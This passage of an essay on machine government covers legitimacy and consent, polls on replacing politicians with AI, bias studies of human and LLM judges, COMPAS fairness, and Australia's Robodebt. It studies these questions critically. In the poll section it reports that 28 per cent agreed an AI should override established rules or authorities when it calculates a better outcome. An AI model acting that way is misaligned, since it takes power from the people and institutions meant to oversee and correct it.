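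Accommodation means keeping the algorithms while keeping people involved. The simplest way is human review. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make certain important decisions about them. But a reviewer cannot properly check a decision that nobody can interpret. Lawmakers could allow only systems that people can interpret, but society would then lose some of the benefits. Most citizens and judges would still need specialists to explain the systems, which would put Estlund's experts in charge again.

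Danaher had earlier proposed improving people's minds with drugs or implants. He now thinks this would help ordinary citizens keep up with experts, but not with a system that sorts billions of pieces of data in ways no human mind does. He discusses "sousveillance", in which citizens turn cameras and recorders on the authorities, more briefly. The cleaner could film the official who stopped her payment, but the film would not show how the algorithm reached its decision.

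Everyone could also be given a private AI assistant to explain the government's systems. Danaher's evidence comes from chess, where teams of humans and computers were then playing the best games. Top players could be a liability in these teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen with a good assistant might likewise do best by deferring to it, and would then be obeying the assistant as well as the government's systems. Chatbots have since made such assistants cheap, and one could give the cleaner a fluent explanation in seconds, but she would still need some way to tell whether it was the real reason.

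Danaher also considers merging human minds with the algorithms. He calls this idea fanciful, and a merger might leave no separate individuals with a right to take part. His best hope is that the law will restrict governments to systems the ablest people can understand, while enhancement brings everyone else up to that level. He doubts that the technology will arrive in time.

### Whether a machine owes anyone a reason

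Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies the matter. On his account, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because an opaque government goes on to breach its obligations to the public and violate the public's rights. Algorithms, however, do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant way. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to them with less force, and people who think algocracy is illegitimate need a new argument.

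A minister who stops the cleaner's payment and refuses to say why wrongs her, because he owes her a reason, but a flood that ruins her flat does not wrong her, because a flood has no duties. If a governing machine has no duties either, it does not wrong her by failing to explain its decisions.

Volkov has found a real gap. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the wider debate, arguing that critics of automated decision systems often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on the subject.

 

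But a governing machine, unlike a flood, has to be built and put in power by people. According to Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough reasons to judge whether its government is legitimate. Handing government over to a machine does not release them from that duty.

This answers Volkov only while the designers are alive. After a century of machine government they would be dead, and no official would have the power to give the cleaner's grandchildren a reason and act on their reply. It would be odd to conclude that all was well because nobody had wronged the grandchildren. They would have lost the standing of people to whom their rulers owe something. That may be the new argument Volkov asks for, but its supporters would have to explain why the loss matters to people who are otherwise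 content.

### What democracy is for

Lechterman makes that question harder by imagining an "algocrat", a machine that has read everything and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Some philosophers value democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and make people prosperous. If a machine could do all this better, and engineers had dealt with its biases and exposure to hackers, these philosophers would have to support it. Lechterman thinks they would even have a moral obligation to hand over power.

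Other philosophers value democracy as part of social equality. When a king rules, his power suggests that he is wiser or worthier than his subjects. Lechterman doubts that this defence of democracy works against the algocrat, which would not live among people or collect privileges from them. But it may still work against a fixed directive, because the people who wrote it would have had far more influence over everyone's life than any later citizen could, which is a serious inequality even if they are dead.

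Lechterman finds a defence based on alienation more promising. Citizens of a democracy can see its laws as partly their own work, but they could not see a machine's laws that way, however well the laws served them. He isn't sure how much this matters, since many people might give up that sense of authorship for a large reduction in injustice. It is also easy to exaggerate how much authorship voters feel. In a country of 50 million, the cleaner's vote hardly ever decides anything, and she may not feel that the rule on back pay is her work at all. But in a democracy the rule changes if she persuades enough people, whereas a machine government could keep it even then.

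The law professor Michael Livermore thinks that democracy also depends on officials who can say no. His essay *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* appeared in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, after Albania announced that Diella would choose its public suppliers. He accepts that better design could fix many of the faults in such systems, but he worries more that they may be too efficient. Officials in a liberal democracy argue with their superiors, demand justifications and delay orders they oppose, which makes tyranny harder.

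Livermore thinks that even an elected government should meet some resistance from the people who work for it. Smith, by contrast, counts officials' departures from instructions as agency costs and wants machines to remove them. Livermore uses "algocracy" only for algorithms that support human institutions, and calls a system without such resistance an "algoarchy". Having isolated workers click "approve" would not prevent an algoarchy. Even in awarding contracts, Livermore distinguishes an official who favours a relative from one who sends work to an emerging community to help bring it into political life, and an algorithm built to stop favouritism might block both.

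Friction can also protect injustice. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials in southern states used delay and obstruction to keep them for years. Livermore's argument also depends largely on results. People would have less need of disobedient clerks if they could be certain that a machine would never become tyrannical. They could not be certain, and that is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a good machine would have no right to rule.

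### Agreeing to what one cannot foresee

Citizens' consent might give a machine that right, just as the cleaner's neighbour may run her bank account if she asks him to.

Abiri explains why good performance cannot replace this authorisation. Checking whether an AI system safely pursues the right objectives does not settle who had the right to choose and enforce them. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. This differs from an actual moral right, since people can believe that a tyrant rules rightfully, but his example of social media is still useful. The platforms let far more people reach a wide audience, yet the public kept asking why a few companies should make the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary without showing why the company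 should have its power.

People also need some understanding of what they authorise. Someone who signs a contract in a language she cannot read has hardly agreed to its terms, but a patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing any chemistry if she knows what it is for and what might go wrong. Abiri does not ask for a full account of every decision. Where one is impossible, he suggests published principles, short plain-language letters of explanation, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed.

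Hardly anyone could foresee what a machine would do with a directive to make people happy and treat them equally, even though everyone knows what the words mean. Hibbard himself chose maximin and later had to give it up because of consequences he had not fully worked out. A voter can like the sound of "happiness and equality" without agreeing to any particular formula, or to the evictions it might lead to. Voters misjudge human governments as well, but they can vote differently once they see the results.

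### What people told pollsters

Lechterman begins with a survey by IE University in Spain in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The university had asked a rather different question two years earlier.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* surveyed 2,576 adults in eight countries through an online panel, asking how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". It reported that 25 per cent were somewhat or totally in favour, with national figures from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands. The eight national figures average 29 per cent, and the university does not explain why this differs from the 25 per cent it reported. It aimed for 300 people per country, so even with perfectly random samples, a national figure could easily be wrong by 5 points.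 The university's press announcement, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, added a comparison with politicians that was not in the question.

The 51 per cent comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), a survey of 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China. The question was about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving their seats to an AI algorithm with access to the respondent's data "to maximise your interests". Support was 66 per cent in Spain, 31 per cent in Britain, 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in China. The university again chose a bolder headline, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

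The two surveys do not show that support doubled. In 2019 people considered an AI that would make important national decisions, with no promised benefit. In 2021 the AI would hold only some of the seats, and each person was told that it would serve their own interests, which it could not do for everyone at once. The 2021 proposal would also have removed some politicians, and the political scientist König (2023) warns in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence* that people may simply have wanted a smaller parliament.

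Other answers from 2021 suggest that enthusiasm for AI was not very deep. Only 15 per cent of Europeans would rather have a robot than a human drive them home in a taxi, so at least 36 per cent must have supported the algorithm in parliament while preferring a human taxi driver.

People are more cautious when pollsters mention supervision. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), 59 per cent of Europeans accepted the use of AI to decide who gets welfare benefits and how much, but only 12 per cent would accept it without human supervision. Nearly 87 per cent thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for public services such as these. About 21 per cent would trust an app to vote for them.

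The Collective Intelligence Project runs international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the result differently, saying that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. The Index's claim seems to come from comparing these two separate ratings, and someone who trusted both would count towards each.

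Fewer people thought that AI would decide better. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives a figure of nearly 38 per cent, from a round with 1,052 people in 68 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project gives 36.6 per cent in a post on a later round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58 per cent for a similar question about local representatives, but this may be a mix-up with the figure for trust. On a question closer to machine government, the same review reports that 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

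People can also trust someone without wanting to be ruled by them. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) quotes the project's finding that only family doctors and public research institutions rank above AI for trust, but few people would conclude from this that family doctors should govern.

IE University thinks that support for AI in 2019 probably had to do with mistrust of politicians. That is plausible, but these surveys cannot establish it because they did not test whether changing people's trust in their leaders would change their support for AI. König's survey of Germans gives some reason for doubt. Populists, who tend to be hostile to political elites, appeared to oppose AI in political decisions. The people most willing to accept it thought of democracy as whatever satisfies people's preferences. Germans were sceptical overall,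 and König cites an earlier German study which concluded that people may find AI decisions in the European Union unacceptable even when the results are better. Some citizens seem to share Estlund's view that being right is not enough.

No pollster asked about the whole proposal. People answered without hearing that no official could ever overrule the machine, or that they could not change their minds later.

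### Votes for artificial candidates

Voters in a few elections have been able to choose an AI candidate. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on behalf of an AI candidate. He came third with about 4,000 votes, roughly 9 per cent. In the British general election of 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would discuss policy with voters. He received 179 votes, well under 1 per cent. Lechterman also mentions Alisa, a chatbot put forward against Vladimir Putin in 2018, and SAM, a similar project in New Zealand. None of them had won an election when he wrote.

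The Brighton result is far below the 31 per cent of British people who had liked the idea of an algorithm in parliament. It isn't a fair test of that idea, because voters often avoid candidates who have no chance, and these chatbots were crude. But voting is more serious than answering a survey. Even a win would have shown only limited consent, because in both Tama and Brighton a human would have held the office, and voters could have removed him at the next election.

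### People who never voted

Suppose a country held a referendum on machine government after a long and honest debate, and 70 per cent voted in favour. The other 30 per cent would not have consented in any ordinary sense. People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they can try again, but this would be the last vote that mattered, so the losers could not reverse it and people born later would never have a say.

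John Locke argued in 1689 that a father's promise cannot bind his children. He thought each person consents for himself when he grows up, and may do so tacitly by staying in a country and enjoying its protection. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The reply is even stronger against a network like Chen's, which would manage the whole species and leave people nowhere to emigrate to.

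Living Americans can amend their constitution, though with difficulty, and can elect people who will apply it differently. Their decision to keep it is therefore at least weak evidence that they accept it, even though, as defenders of machine rule can point out, its first supporters died long ago. If nobody could change the directive or replace the machine, their continued existence would be no evidence that people accepted them.

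The 70 per cent may not be able to bind even themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. The comparison with machine government is imperfect, since a good machine might leave people free to live more or less as they pleased. But they would still have given up the power to withdraw their consent, even if the machine turned out differently from what they expected.

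Defenders of machine rule can use Estlund's idea of normative consent to argue that authority doesn't require actual consent. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks the passenger has to obey anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. If a machine could prevent millions of deaths, perhaps it would be wrong for later generations to reject its authority, and it could then rule them without their actual consent.

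This is probably the best argument that a machine could have authority over people who never voted for it. But the flight attendant's authority covers a particular task and ends with the emergency, whereas a machine government would permanently decide about parks, pensions and everything else. Estlund also requires that a justification for political power be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Reasonable people disagree about what happiness is and how much equality matters, so a machine's formula would have trouble meeting that condition.

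Regular votes would answer many of these objections. If citizens voted every twenty years on whether to keep the machine, each generation could give or refuse its consent. But the citizens would then hold the final decision, so this would not be machine government. The vote would also be hard to trust if the machine could manipulate politics, as Hibbard feared.

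## Are machines more impartial than human judges?

Supporters of machine government only have to show that a machine would be more impartial than the people it replaced, not that it would be perfectly impartial. Courts are a good source of evidence because judges decide thousands of similar cases and researchers can give a judge and a program the same case file.

### How much depends on the judge

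The outcome of an asylum case in a US immigration court depends heavily on which judge hears it. TRAC (2025), a research organisation that compiles US government records, compared judges' decisions over the six years to August 2025. In the San Francisco court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1 per cent of cases and another in 4.8 per cent.

Comparing judges in different cities would prove little, because their courts hear different kinds of cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports that Chinese applicants succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time and Mexicans only 15 per cent. But within one court, cases mostly go to judges at random, so two judges with hundreds of cases each should see a similar mix. As early as 2007, according to TRAC, judges' denial rates in New York ranged from 9.5 to 91.6 per cent.

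Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that an asylum applicant's chances depended strongly on having a lawyer, on the judge's gender and on the judge's previous work. Applicants with lawyers may win more often because their cases are presented better, which would not show that judges are partial. A difference that depends on the judge's gender is much harder to defend.

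A single program could end this lottery, but it could be consistent without being impartial. TRAC (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026. By then the government had fired many judges and others had resigned. Over two fiscal years 279 left, about 38 per cent of the number employed at the start. Judges who deny nearly every case are very consistent. A program that copied either of the two San Francisco judges would be consistent too, but applicants' chances would depend on which judge it copied.

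The best-known evidence against human judges' impartiality links their rulings to meal breaks. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger and colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a food break, the figure returned to about 65 per cent.

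Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with lawyers. Andreas Glöckner added in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting long cases just before lunch would produce part of the drop even if they weren't hungry. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for whether prisoners had lawyers. Hunger may have some effect, but it probably can't explain a fall to nearly zero.

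*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) still mentions the "hungry judge" effect, along with an experiment that is better evidence. German legal professionals rolled dice that researchers had loaded to give a high or low number, then sentenced an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled the high number gave longer sentences, although the facts were the same.

### The bail study

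A judge who sets bail is partly making a prediction that can later be checked. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race. They then tested it on defendants whose records they had not used in training.

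By one estimate, a program that ranked defendants by their risk of missing court could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Judges released about half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

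The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might have jailed a man for making threats in the courtroom, while the program might have released him because the records didn't mention the threats. The researchers partly addressed this problem by using differences in leniency between judges who see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, let the program choose ten of them to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. This comparison requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, and the program did better than the strict judges.

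The data can't show what would happen if the program released people whom even lenient judges jailed, so the estimates of 25 and 42 per cent assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much their result depended on this assumption, and thought it would hold even if the assumption was fairly inaccurate.

They also trained a program to imitate the judges' own decisions, and it did better than the judges. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual habits because of something they saw in court, they often made a worse decision. Most of the estimated gain remained even when the researchers stopped the program from jailing a larger share of black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

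The study is strong evidence that a program can forecast more accurately than judges, but a bail decision can involve more than a forecast. A judge may release a mother, knowing she could miss her court date, because her children would otherwise go into care.

### Following the law without sympathy

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read a whole case and write a judgment. The law professor Eric Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran compared one with real judges by repeating an experiment on judges with the model in their place.

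*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether a rather weak precedent, an earlier decision on the same point, supported the lower court, and whether legally irrelevant details made the defendant more or less sympathetic. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

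In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different instructions, but none made it behave more like the judges. They call it a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rules and leaves out other considerations.

The human data in this comparison come from only 32 judges, tested by Spamann and Klöhn, so a few different votes would have changed the result a good deal. A larger experiment had somewhat different results. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case. Some judges had to follow a fixed rule and others a flexible standard. The study found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that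 sympathy did. Their summary for a legal blog, which Lutzi (2023) published under the same title, does report some bias in favour of the person suing.

Posner and Saran used this second case for a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, in which GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may depart from the obvious answer for good reason. The case also had a clear answer that the researchers could check, unlike many cases that reach a senior court. And the models' training data might have included the original experiments.

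It isn't obvious that following precedent so strictly makes a better judge. Suppose the cleaner appeals about her back pay, and an earlier case says that pay counts in the month it arrives. A formalist will rule against her, while a kinder judge may find a way to help. But that judge might then rule against another claimant with the same payslips and a less appealing manner, and strict judging protects him from that.

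Posner's doubts start from a question he asked in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*: "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students lack experience in many ways and their respect for precedent may not be a fault.

A better argument is that judges help to correct the law. When a rule has an absurd result, a court may make an exception, and later courts may adopt it. A court of strict formalists would leave the problem to the legislature. This might do less harm under machine government, where the lawmaking program could change the rule the next day, but only if that program identified the result as bad.

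Posner also worries that models train on published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of how judges decide. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study left the defendant's character out of their reasons, though it seems to have influenced them. Learning only the official story could be an advantage, since it describes how judges are supposed to behave. But Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision either. He wants a human to decide cases that could go either way "so we can argue about it."

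### Changing one fact at a time

Models look less impartial when they have to choose a number, such as the length of a prison sentence. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether a court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions of the facts. They removed cases where the detail might properly matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case, and asked 16 models for prison sentences.

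On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of cases. Some of these changes were random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. But in 14 of the 15 models in the main test, more details shifted sentences consistently in one direction than chance could explain. The defendant's wealth had a consistent effect in 10 of 13 models. Women generally received shorter sentences where sex mattered, and defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones where registration mattered. Earlier research had found the same biases in human courts.

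Models whose sentences came closer to the real ones also tended to be more biased. Hu and colleagues think that models learn the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. None of the models was very accurate, and the average error was more than five years. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so newer ones may do better. In this sample, however, more recently released models were not less biased.

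The order of the evidence matters too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, which Polish lawyers, judges and members of the public had already rated for guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. People gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. So did GPT-4o and, much less strongly, the newer GPT-5.2.

Asking for a fair and careful decision didn't remove the effect of order. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced the effect by about a third of a point. When Bessis and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer, the effect grew by about 0.4 points. A court that knew order was a problem could average the results of both orders, which would be far easier with a program than with a judge.

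Other tests also found mixed results. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* found that prestige influenced models less than it influenced people, but that models were more likely than people to think better of someone's character because that person had been wronged. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, asked 20 models to act as jurors with different political views, producing about 432,000 decisions. Emotional pleas could make a juror harsher, and the assigned ideology strongly affected the severity of the verdict. A government that controlled the instructions could therefore choose the politics of every AI juror in the country.

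The models did best where a legal rule gave a definite answer, and worse where they had to judge how guilty someone was or how long a sentence should be. A machine government would have to handle both kinds of question. Its courts would be easier to test for bias than human ones, though, because testers could give a machine the same case twice and change only the defendant's wealth, while a human judge would remember the first hearing.

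### Why impartiality has no single measure

Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that people agree judges should be fair until they have to define fairness. Fairness has several parts, such as accuracy, that can conflict. Hu and colleagues give an invented example in which the proper sentence for a crime is 150 months, but a program gives men 100 months and women 200. The program is biased against women, yet it is equally inaccurate for both sexes because each sentence is wrong by 50 months. A test that compared only the size of the errors would miss the bias.

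The same problem arose with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

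Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides' figures were roughly right, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rate was higher among the black defendants.

A simpler example shows how this happens. In each of two groups of 100 people, a program flags some as dangerous:

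| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who do not | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Raising group B's rate to match would mean flagging 12 more harmless people, and only 16 of the group's 32 flags would then be correct.

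The general relation, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *c*

where *f* is the share of harmless people wrongly flagged, *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of flags that are correct, and *c* is the share of reoffenders caught. If two groups have the same *v* and *c* but a different *p*, they must have a different *f*, unless the program never flags a harmless person or never catches anyone. If the program's verdict must also be equally reliable for people it does not flag, prediction has to be perfect. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

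Predictions of reoffending are far from perfect. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, roughly the same as people recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. Reoffending rates are also uncertain because they usually count arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, more of its residents will appear to reoffend, even if people behave the same way everywhere.

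This arithmetic applies to human judges too, so it is not a reason to prefer them. But judges can be vague about which kind of equality they are aiming for, while a program's designers have to choose one. A directive to treat people equally would not settle whether a machine should use ProPublica's standard or Northpointe's. A black defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to want equal error rates, while the victim of a crime by someone the program failed to flag might prefer the most accurate prediction.

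### What courts allow now

Courts have mostly accepted AI as an adviser. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, but barred them from letting a score determine the sentence and required that they receive written warnings about the scores' limits. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of 112 US federal judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30 per cent used AI for legal research. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen of Stanford, who found AI doing both administrative and judicial tasks.

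Some judges also use chatbots to interpret words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this, and the answer did not decide the case. Supporters hope that models can show how ordinary people use language, so that interpretation depends less on the judge. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute that this would make judging more objective. Ho gives a good reason for doubt in The Verge, which is that a chatbot's makers train and tune it to produce certain kinds of answers, so it is not a reference work on American English. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the broader objection that supporters have not explained what makes a computer's words a legitimate interpretation of the law.

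China's courts use more software, but the Supreme People's Court stated in a December 2022 opinion that AI may assist judges and must never decide in their place, however advanced it becomes. Judges may refuse its help and remain responsible for their rulings. The court also encouraged the use of software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge may ignore the warning, but she will probably hesitate to do so if her superiors can see it too.

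In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it had ever had a project, or even the ambition, to build a "robot judge" for small claims. It was looking at ways to automate some procedural steps, such as those for undisputed payment orders. The story that Estonia has a robot judge, which often appears in discussions of AI, comes from a 2019 article in *Wired*. The article, which the ministry called misleading, reported that the ministry wanted a machine to decide claims worth less than €7,000.

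Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a decision made outside the courts, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. It analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles the association's head, Bridget McCormack, who used to correct lower courts' mistakes as chief justice of Michigan.

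Others want to remove the reviewer. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025), written by the builders of an automated arbitration system, argues that such arbitration would be predictable, efficient and "very cheap". The builders have a product to promote, but a low price matters to someone like the cleaner, who could not afford a lawyer to recover £300. The paper begins, rather surprisingly, with a passage from Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" saying that no one can stop the Machines.

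Arbitration at least depends on agreement, and machine government would not have the agreement of anyone who had not voted for it. A customer may agree to arbitration just by ticking a box when she buys a phone, but that agreement covers only her dispute with the phone company. If the arbitration is corrupt or grossly unfair, she can usually still ask a human judge to set the decision aside.

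## What happened when governments let machines decide

Some governments have given software a large part in decisions about people who claim benefits or bid for public contracts, and they didn't need those people's consent. Australia used a computer to calculate debts, and the Netherlands used one to identify possible fraudsters. Albania gave a chatbot a seat in the cabinet, and the United Arab Emirates wants AI to help write its laws. Each government handed over one part of governing, and people kept the power to stop the system.

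### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office has records of what employers paid the same person, usually over a longer period. From 2004 a computer compared the two sets of records nationwide and found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of them.

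In 2015 the government began handing the rest of the job to a scheme that the press later named Robodebt. Services Australia, which now runs the benefit system, lists four successive versions, the first of them manual. The automated version started in July 2016. By the end of that year, officials thought it could send 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

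The scheme's goal was to save money. The minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure, and the government expected to recover A$1.5 billion from people it had supposedly overpaid. The software's most important operation was division, so it was not AI in any interesting sense.

A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later described the method in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints. When the two sets of records disagreed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or accepted the tax office's figure, the system divided the total her employer had declared evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated that average as her actual earnings in each one.

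Suppose a young man works full time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January he leaves to study, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, and claims a student benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$400 a fortnight. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, and his employer reports A$26,000 for the year without saying when he stopped work. That averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

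| While he was studying | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$200 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$300 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,900 |

He reported his income correctly and owes nothing, but the system bills him for A$3,900. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but people who need benefits for part of a year tend to have pay that varies.

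Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the government's data for the commission, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He adds that averaging contradicted benefit policies governments had developed since the 1980s. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction when he first suspected the method in 2017: "they can't possibly have done that".

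The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the department to the people it said owed it money. Disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from a job they had left five years before, because the scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010. Some alleged debts were older than the records the tax office asks people to keep, and the letters did not explain how the system had calculated them. A Senate inquiry noted that this created an awkward incentive, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

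Many people could have overruled the system, and ministers could have cancelled it at any time. Before the launch, officials had legal advice that the plan was unlawful, but they left the advice in draft. In 2017 an employee, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns inside the department. The ombudsman investigated the same year and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but the averaging continued.

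Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the department continued to use it. A successful appeal cancelled only that claimant's debt. The commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions, so that claimants could find out whether others had already won on the same argument.

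The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government faced a Federal Court challenge from Deanna Amato and agreed to orders that her averaged debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. According to Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. It was also a poor way to save money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, and a later settlement provided for A$751 million in repayments.

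The Royal Commission began work in 2022, after an election brought in a new government. It heard from the mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its report, quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes says averaging was only one of the many ways the scheme failed the public.

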